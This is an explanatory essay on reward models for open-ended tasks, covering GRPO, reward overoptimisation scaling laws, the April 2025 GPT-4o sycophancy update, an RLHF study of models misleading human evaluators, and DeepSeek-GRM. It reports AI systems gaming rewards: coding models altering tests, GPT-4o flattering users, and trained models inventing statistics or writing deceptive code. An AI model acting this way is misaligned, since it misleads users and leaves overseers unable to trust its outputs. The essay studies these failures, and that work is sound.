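# Generalist reward models for open-ended reasoning: whether they can exist and whether they can be trusted

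## What a reward model does and why open-ended answers are hard to score

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to give useful answers. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, the answer receives a score, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. A short program can score arithmetic or computer code, but no such program exists for advice, analysis or a research plan, so developers use a reward model, a second model that takes the prompt and the answer and returns a score. Most reward models work well only on tasks close to their training data. A generalist reward model would score answers accurately in any domain, including domains where nobody has a correct answer to compare against. It is not yet known whether anyone can build one, or on what grounds anyone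 else should trust it.

### How a score changes the model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Training shifts those probabilities. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert summarizes the procedure as sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model's weights slightly to make the correct answers more likely, and repeating the process with the same questions.

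A common version of the cycle is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of answers to one question, 64 of them in that paper, and a reward model scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

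Answer *i*, with score r_i, gets the value (r_i − mean) / standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 7, 5, 5 and 3 get values of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do four answers with scores of 7.01, 7.00, 7.00 and 6.99. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences, so noise in the second decimal of a reward model's output can change the policy as much as a real difference in quality. A checker that returns only 1 or 0 can't produce such small differences, and when it gives every answer in a group the same mark, those answers don't change the policy's probabilities.

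Developers usually penalise the policy for drifting too far from its starting point. This is the KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of (probability now / probability under the reference model). An answer that has become ten times as probable enters that average at about 2.3. The penalty's weight, β, is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and zero, meaning no penalty, in the runs of Yin and colleagues. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the direction depends on the score, because a small step towards worse answers is penalised as much as a small step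 towards better ones.

### What a program can check and what it cannot

Verifiable rewards are scores from a fixed check, which can be simple. In one of Lambert's examples, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 and puts its final number in a marked box. A program extracts the number, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0. Here 77 is the reference answer, which the check takes as correct. In another example, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and a program runs the code on a few inputs with known outputs. A test suite like this needs no reference answer and will pass any program that works. Lambert adds that most such set-ups don't use a learned reward model, since training in these domains seldom over-optimises the check. It does sometimes happen, though. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, cites coding models that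 subtly altered the tests in order to pass them. A person who suspects this can read the tests and run them again.

An open-ended task has many acceptable answers, and no rule or answer key determines which are good. In one such task, a woman writes that her father, who is on blood thinners, hit his head this morning and feels fine, and she asks what to do. In another, a biologist asks for a plan to find out why a cell line keeps dying.

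Simple scoring methods fail when a prompt has many good answers. A program cannot score the reply to the daughter by comparing it with one stored reply, because a different reply may be just as good or better. Majority voting does not work either. Some methods for mathematics do without reference answers by sampling many solutions and treating the most common final answer as correct. *SARL* (2026) tests a training method on competition mathematics and on open-ended prompts, but drops the majority-vote baseline for the open-ended prompts because they may not have a consensus answer.

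It is also hard to decide what the score should measure. Even for a simple request to explain opportunity cost, Lambert lists clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. The reply to the daughter has to be medically right (her father needs urgent assessment even if he feels well), but it also fails her if it buries this under six paragraphs of accurate pharmacology. Someone has to decide how much completeness to give up for brevity. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, compares this problem with a 1947 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The theorem shows that a single number per option can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy certain axioms, including that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The lecture argues that human preferences about model answers meet essentially none of these conditions, because they drift during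 and after labelling, depend on framing, and for complex answers can be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), which no assignment of numbers can represent.

The hardest difficulty, I would say for anyone who wants to validate a score, lies with the experts.

 

Two physicians may disagree about how alarmed the daughter should be, and both may have good reasons. The biologist's plan is hard to score because its quality will only become clear after months of lab work, and a grader has perhaps an hour. When graders cannot check the substance of an answer, their labels record how it looks. The developers will probably test the finished reward model on the same kind of labels, so the test will not reveal the error. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trains reward models by comparing their critiques with human-written ones, acknowledges that its method may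 not carry over to fully open-ended tasks because there are no human critiques or verifiable signals to use.

Yin and colleagues tested whether training only on checkable tasks also improves a model on other tasks. They trained one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, several times with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward between runs. They measured mathematics by accuracy on 500 problems, and conversation by AlpacaEval 2, which reports how often a judge (a language model that grades answers) prefers the trained model's reply to a baseline reply.

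| Training | Mathematics (%) | Conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, verifiable reward | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Some of the benefit does spread to conversation, but less than half of what the reward model achieved. More checkable data did not close the gap. A model from an earlier project, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, reached 30.3 on conversation. The figure of 61.2 needs some caution because the replies were scored by another language model, which may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model, and no expert read them. Longer and more heavily formatted answers do not explain the gap, which persisted on a second benchmark after a correction for style. The mathematics results are perhaps more interesting for the prospects of a generalist, because a reward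 model without access to reference answers raised accuracy almost as much as the answer key did. This suggests that a score learned from preferences carries some information about correctness.

### From comparisons to a number

People find it hard to give an essay 6.5 out of 10 consistently and easier to say which of two essays they prefer. The standard reward model therefore learns from pairs. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the method from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which each answer has a hidden score r and

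P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Training adjusts the reward model so that answers people chose score higher than those they rejected. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

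The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same 73% as scores of 1 and 0, so a score has no meaning by itself, and a high score doesn't mean the answer is good. The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if they don't. And the same gap of 1 can mean either that everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes chooses B, or that 73% of raters firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. For the reply about the head injury, those are very different situations, particularly if the 27% are the neurologists.

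A scalar reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A generative reward model instead writes a critique of the answer, and developers read the score from the text, for instance from a final line that gives the answer 3 out of 5. Writing a critique takes more computation, but it can explain what is wrong with the answer, and the model can do more reasoning on hard cases.

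The literature is divided on which kind scores better. Lambert reports that generative models tend to score lower than existing trained reward models on the usual evaluations. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that in some reasoning settings generative models typically do better when both kinds start from the same base model, especially at picking the best of several answers. Both findings can hold because they concern different tasks. Lambert is describing general preference benchmarks, while Liu and colleagues consider only reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code, and neither comparison covers the biologist's plan.

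### What "generalist" and "trusted" mean

Wu requires a generalist reward model to accept a single answer, a pair or a larger set, to give accurate rewards across domains, and to give better rewards when it has more computing time per judgement. His example domains are question answering, mathematical reasoning and code generation, and much of the work in each can be checked. Accuracy on questions with no recorded correct answer is a stricter requirement, which makes the idea valuable but is also the hardest to test.

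Trust in such a model can mean that its scores agree with experts' scores on ordinary answers, that the scores stay right when a policy trains against them, or that outsiders can check the model themselves. A reward model may be trustworthy in one of these senses but not the others.

Agreement with experts is the easiest to measure. A benchmark supplies pairs of answers in which the better one is known, and a reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Liu and colleagues warn that many reward models, especially scalar ones, lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the answers changes. They also warn that accuracy on such benchmarks may not predict how useful a reward model is in reinforcement learning.

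The reason is that training reinforces whatever raises the score, and the score is only a proxy for the quality that developers want. Suppose that one answer in a thousand has a quirk that the reward model greatly overrates. A benchmark of a few hundred ordinary pairs will probably miss it. In training with 64 answers per question, the quirk turns up in about one group in sixteen, and if the other 63 answers score alike, it receives a normalised reward of nearly 8. The policy then produces the quirk more often. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy reward rises while the intended quality stalls or falls. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the general mechanism, in which the policy's answers move away from the reward model's training data as the policy changes, and the reward model has to extrapolate. *DeepSeekMath*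 had already addressed this in 2024 with a variant that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data. This requires new, correct labels, which are available for mathematics but mostly not for medical advice.

Wu describes most reward models as black boxes and argues that their opacity hinders human oversight. A sceptical physician can check whether a written critique missed the blood thinners, which she can't do with a score alone. But Wu cautions that the consistency and faithfulness of such explanations still need study, because the text may not reflect what produced the score.

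People in the field have said they lacked this kind of reward. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model of the day "just a vibe check" in a post excerpted by Willison (2024). He objected that it scored what raters tend to like instead of whether the problem was solved, and that a policy soon learned to game it. He added that nobody had convincingly shown full reinforcement learning in an open domain at scale, and asked how to give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. OpenAI's o1 followed a month later and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but their successes came from verifiable rewards and did not answer his question. In May 2025 Wu's survey still listed generalist reward models under future directions, with DeepSeek-GRM as a recent attempt.

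AI labs have since used model-written rewards in production, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2. They generally combine these with verifiable rewards, which still cover the tasks that a program can check.

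## Rewards learned from human preferences: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to curb the behaviour. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

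Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and OpenAI published two accounts of how it came about. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), comparing it to a good post-mortem after a server outage. It describes how the company constructs a reward and tests the result.

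### How the reward changed

OpenAI trains each update by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave) and whether users like them. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the resulting model. The April update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including newer data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

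The new signal was informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without any signal getting worse. OpenAI published no weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and the rest on the thumbs signal, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With 60% on the primary signal, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Even a lead this small can affect training, because a method like GRPO reinforces replies that score above their group's average.

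Choosing the weights is difficult because Bradley-Terry scores are only guaranteed to be comparable between answers to the same prompt, as Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. When Yin and colleagues mixed a reward model with a verifier in one training run, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer in scale to the verifier's. A different divisor would have weighted the two halves of the training differently.

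### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets for things like mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy as such. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good test results, despite the unease of a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

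The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test's metrics include those ratings along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to win approval by agreeing with people will do well on such a test because it agrees with them. OpenAI says only that the test lacked the right signals. The experts, who had no score to go by, came closest to identifying the problem.

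Most of the remedies concern testing. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try new versions early, and announce even minor updates. It said less about the reward itself. In its first post, it promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily but didn't explain how to measure it.

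The explanation of what caused the sycophancy is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company published no comparison training run without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, and it says that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases. So outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the new reward.

### Why more optimisation can make answers worse

Two and a half years earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI had studied the underlying problem under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure how far one can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. This required a great many quality judgements, and human ones were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called it the gold model and counted an answer as good if this model scored it highly.

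The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy in two ways, tracking both the proxy score and the gold score. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. The second was reinforcement learning, which updates the weights.

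With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Then

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

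reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Both can depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n. With 1,000 answers it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 (values chosen for illustration, not taken from the paper), the gold score would develop like this:

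| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A score of 0 is the initial policy's average, and the unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady progress down to the last row, but would have lost a third of the improvement by then. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula on up to 1,000 answers and checked it at 60,000, so the far end of the curve was a prediction. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence for the same improvement, and its curve bends more slowly. It peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

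Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The real share of any proxy gain is then the gold score's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half the gain is real. Such noise makes progress slower than it looks but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to the proxy's errors on answers unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will then learn to write answers well past the length that benefits readers. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments.

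Proxies that were larger or trained on more data were harder to over-optimise. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size learned almost nothing. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. A KL penalty, the usual protection, didn't raise the gold score the policy could reach at a given KL distance. It had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

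They also predicted what happens if developers collect fresh labels and retrain the proxy during optimization, as *DeepSeekMath* later did for mathematics. Splitting the distance into k equal stages adds βd log k to the final gold score if the coefficients stay the same across stages. They derived this from their formula but did not test it.

Methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning to these methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's preferences. The formula fits with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

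For a long time nobody had a clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√(min{log M, K}),

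where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The fit was close, with R² between 97% and 99%.

They also derive the rule from a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of these is on average at most σ√(2 log(2M)) above the mean. A developer can't use the comparisons to find anything much better than that best answer. A separate argument shows that a policy with KL budget K can gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller of the two limits applies, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget would prevent some of the possible improvement, while a larger one would let the policy start to exploit the proxy's errors.

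Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Collecting that many comparisons may be feasible with clicks from ChatGPT users, but not in an expert domain such as neurology, where each comparison might need twenty minutes of a neurologist's time.

All of these experiments treat a model's score as the true quality of an answer, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. Their set-up can't show what happens when people prefer an answer that only looks right, because then the labels are wrong before anyone trains a proxy on them.

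### Whether training teaches models to mislead people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference rewards. The researchers chose tasks that look open-ended to a hurried reader but have known correct answers, so that they could compare the answers people approved with the correct ones.

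In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code for a competition-style problem. Wen and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters. For reading, they used two reward models, one built from human judgements of such arguments and one from general chat preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves. It agreed with individual evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

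They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience, and paid them more for correct verdicts. Each evaluator had three minutes per reading question, with access to the passage, or ten minutes per program, which they could run. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | Wrong outputs accepted (%) |
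|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss on a question with two answers. They made as much effort after the models were trained as before, using the full three minutes on reading both times and spending slightly longer on programs afterwards. The trained models got better at defending wrong answers. Some invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Others wrote tangled programs that failed the real test suite but passed every test the evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often.

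There is good reason to doubt that these numbers describe ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the published code and found that the training program cut each passage from about 5,000 tokens on average to fewer than 500. For some 86 to 88% of the questions, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer, so the policy could only guess and then argue for its guess. The reward models saw no passage at all and could only score how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

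They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, using a newer base model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. In another run, they kept the newer model but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance without falling, so they concluded that reward hacking had disappeared in this run too. But if reward hacking includes a rising reward while quality stalls, this run probably still shows it.

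Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage on purpose because real graders can't read long documents for every answer. Their critics object that judges in the earlier work had other aids for checking an argument, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentioned these choices.

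The reading results are not valid as a description of normal preference training. But the defence is partly persuasive for open-ended tasks, where graders often lack the means to check an answer. The grader who has an hour to assess the biologist's plan is more like a reward model without the passage than one with it. Interpreted this way, the experiment shows what a policy learns when neither it nor the grader has access to the truth, which is a narrower finding than the title suggests.

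The programming result holds up better. The training software also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the result rests on only ten evaluators, nine of whom made more errors when judging the model after training, and the statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.049). Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of either study. They accept that optimising for human approval rewards models for misleading people, and say this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback, but they think paid annotators are a different matter. The GPT-4o update fits that distinction, since its new signal came from users.

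### What preference rewards do well

The experiment by Yin and colleagues is the strongest evidence in favour of preference rewards. The runs described earlier changed the prompts and the reward together, but the full experiment tests each set of prompts with each reward, so it can show which of the two matters. The prompts cover mathematics, chat, and questions with reference answers from many subjects, most of them scientific.

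| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Code | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
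| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics and code scores hardly change with the prompts or the reward, so the reward model nearly matches the verifier on code too. The conversation scores depend on the combination of prompts and reward. With mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model adds only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Keeping the reward model but switching from mathematics to chat prompts adds another 27. Training with a reward model can only improve qualities that differ between responses to the same prompt, and two correct solutions to an algebra problem don't differ much in ways that a reader cares about.

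The result also held with other models. Training with two smaller reward models from the same family led to lower scores on AlpacaEval 2 (about 54) and slightly higher ones on Arena-Hard. A larger policy showed the same pattern, as did a policy from a different family. Training that last policy on chat prompts with the reward model raised its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 45.9, while training with the verifier left the score almost unchanged.

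The mathematics scores do not show that the reward model can reliably judge whether a hard proof is correct. The verifier kept an advantage on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%) and on a second coding benchmark (61.1% against 56.4%). The chat prompts also included technical material, with about 24% concerning technology and computing and 4.4% concerning mathematics or statistics. A run with only about 1,000 chat prompts had already raised the mathematics score from 71.6 to 76.4. Such quick gains from such different rewards suggest that training mostly brought out skills the base model already had, and a reward model could do that without being able to judge hard proofs reliably.

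The conversation scores depend on the judge. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both have a judge compare the trained model's replies with those of another model, which is GPT-4 Turbo in AlpacaEval 2 and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 in Arena-Hard. The judge in both was a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. According to its judgments, a model with 4 billion parameters beats GPT-4 Turbo 61% of the time.

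Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, regrade three of the runs:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2 | AlpacaEval 2, Gemini | Arena-Hard, Qwen2 | Arena-Hard, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

With Gemini as the judge, the best model loses to both opponents more often than it wins, and its lead over the mathematics verifier on AlpacaEval 2 shrinks from 31 points to 13. The order stays the same and the differences are well outside Gemini's margin of error, so the advantage over verifiers isn't specific to one judge. But Gemini did not regrade the run that used the reward model on mathematics prompts, so only Qwen2's grades support the rise from 34.3 to 61.2 and the rise from 65.8 to 79.4 on Arena-Hard.

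The experiment supports only the claim that a preference reward produces answers that other language models prefer. This may well hold for human readers too, but no person graded the replies. If the judges' preferences match the reward model's, the benchmark has the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test, where the score and the check on it came from the same source.

The training curves leave the same doubt. Yin and colleagues used no KL penalty, and the chat run's AlpacaEval 2 score was still rising when they stopped, from 42.4 after five passes through the prompts to 45.1 after ten and 61.2 after fifteen. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest there should be a peak somewhere. The run may have ended before reaching it, or quality as a careful reader would judge it may have already peaked, with the decline missed by a judge that shared the reward model's preferences. Human graders could distinguish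 these possibilities by comparing replies from the fifth, tenth and fifteenth passes. Training would account for little of the expense, since each run took only 20 to 27 GPU-hours.

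## A reward model that writes its own principles: DeepSeek-GRM

A scalar reward model trained on thousands of unexplained thumbs-up ratings outputs a score with no explanation. In April 2025 researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes out its reasons. Given a prompt and one or more answers, it lists what a good answer to that prompt should do, criticises each answer against the list, and then scores it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM as a step towards a generalist reward model and begins with what such a model would need.

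### Four demands

Three of the demands match those in Wu's survey, which came out a month later: flexible input (one answer, a pair or a longer list), accuracy in many domains, and better scores when the model uses more computation on each judgement. The fourth is that the model has learned ways of judging that make the extra computation worthwhile.

Most scalar models can't use extra computation in this way, because they return the same score each time they judge the same answer. A generative model writes a different critique each time, so a developer can pool 32 of them. Pooling helps only if the critiques differ in useful ways. If every critique of the reply to the daughter omits the blood thinners, the pooled score won't account for them either. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek hoped that a model that wrote its own criteria would assess different aspects of an answer in different samples.

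DeepSeek-GRM gives each answer its own whole-number score from 1 to 10, written as text for a program to extract, so the same format works for any number of answers. On a benchmark where the model must find the best of several answers, its results differed by half a point or less between seeing them all at once and seeing them in pairs. It can also rate single answers. On a test of spotting mistakes in them, it scored 72.2, where 50 is chance, compared with 69.3 for a scalar model with the same base and 74.3 for GPT-4o.

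### Principles before scores

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, relies on a fixed list of principles written by people. A fixed list may suit safety rules, but criteria for advice about a head injury are of little use for judging a poem. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could write suitable principles for each prompt. They had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for every test item, and kept the principles that led it to the answer already known to be better. The table shows the share of items on which each judge then picked the better answer.

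| Judge | Principles | Difficult chat (%) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o's own principles did not improve its scores, while the filtered ones added between one and two points. Gemma, a weaker open model from Google, gained more on chat. But the filter used the answer key for the same items the judges were then tested on. The experiment therefore shows that some principles lead to better judgements than others, but not whether a model can find the good ones without the key, which the training was meant to teach.

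In the finished system, the prompt supplies four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, detail and relevance) and asks the model for further criteria with weights. In one example, a student asked for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies and metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM gave 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage, 20% to clarity and 20% to how engaging the text was. It scored the two answers 8 and 9, which agreed with the benchmark's label. The scalar model with the same base preferred the answer that DeepSeek-GRM scored 8. DeepSeek-GRM writes the overall score itself, without a program to calculate it from the weights, and Liu and colleagues found that badly chosen weights sometimes led to the wrong result.

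### Training against known preferences

They call the training method self-principled critique tuning. It starts from Gemma-2-27B and has two stages.

The first, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the format. An earlier DeepSeek model made three attempts at each item in a collection of answers with existing preference labels, writing principles, a critique and scores each time. Liu and colleagues discarded every attempt that gave the top score to the wrong answer, and discarded as too easy every item that the model got right all three times. The model failed some items on all three attempts, so they also ran a version in which the prompt revealed the better answer. They fine-tuned Gemma on the remaining 186,000 examples, mixed with about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

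The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, with the reward model as the policy. The model writes four critiques of each item. A critique gets a reward of +1 if it gives the answer with the best label strictly the highest score, and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. If three of the four succeed, each of the three gets a normalised value of +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. For items with a single answer, the score must match a label of correct or incorrect, and Liu and colleagues used only checkable questions. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.08, twice that in *DeepSeekMath*. With a smaller penalty, the model tended to collapse on some kinds of item, such as ordinary chat and harmlessness.

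This reward makes judging a verifiable task, with the preference label as the reference answer. It depends only on whether the scores match the label, not on the content of the principles or the critique. Scores of 8 and 7 get the same reward as scores of 10 and 1, and a sound critique gets no more reward than a confused one whose scores put the responses in the right order.

The method also inherits any flaws in its labels. If the labels favoured flattering responses, for example, the model would learn to write principles that favour them too. The labels came from DeepSeek's internal data and from public datasets, including one of competition mathematics and UltraFeedback, which consists of feedback from AI models. Liu and colleagues relabelled part of UltraFeedback because of its poor quality.

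Within those limits, the training worked. Reinforcement learning alone, without the critiques from the first stage, raised average accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%. The full method reached 69.9%, but only 67.5% without the principles. Removing the mathematics data lowered accuracy on difficult chat from 78.3% to 70.4%, which is perhaps the best sign of generality. The model had learned something from checkable problems that helped it judge conversation, although its accuracy on easy chat rose slightly without that data.

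### Voting over several critiques

DeepSeek-GRM uses more computation by judging the same answers repeatedly and adding up the scores. Suppose three judgements score answers A and B at (7, 7), (8, 6) and (6, 7). Counting wins gives a tie, with one win each, but adding the scores gives A 21 and B 20, so A wins. With 32 judgements, a total can be any whole number from 32 to 320, which allows much finer distinctions than a single score from 1 to 10. DeepSeek-GRM shuffles the answers between judgements because judges can favour whichever comes first.

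A's lead in this example comes entirely from the two-point gap in the second sample. Since training rewarded only the order of the scores, a two-point gap does not necessarily mean more confidence than a one-point gap. Voting still raised accuracy on average.

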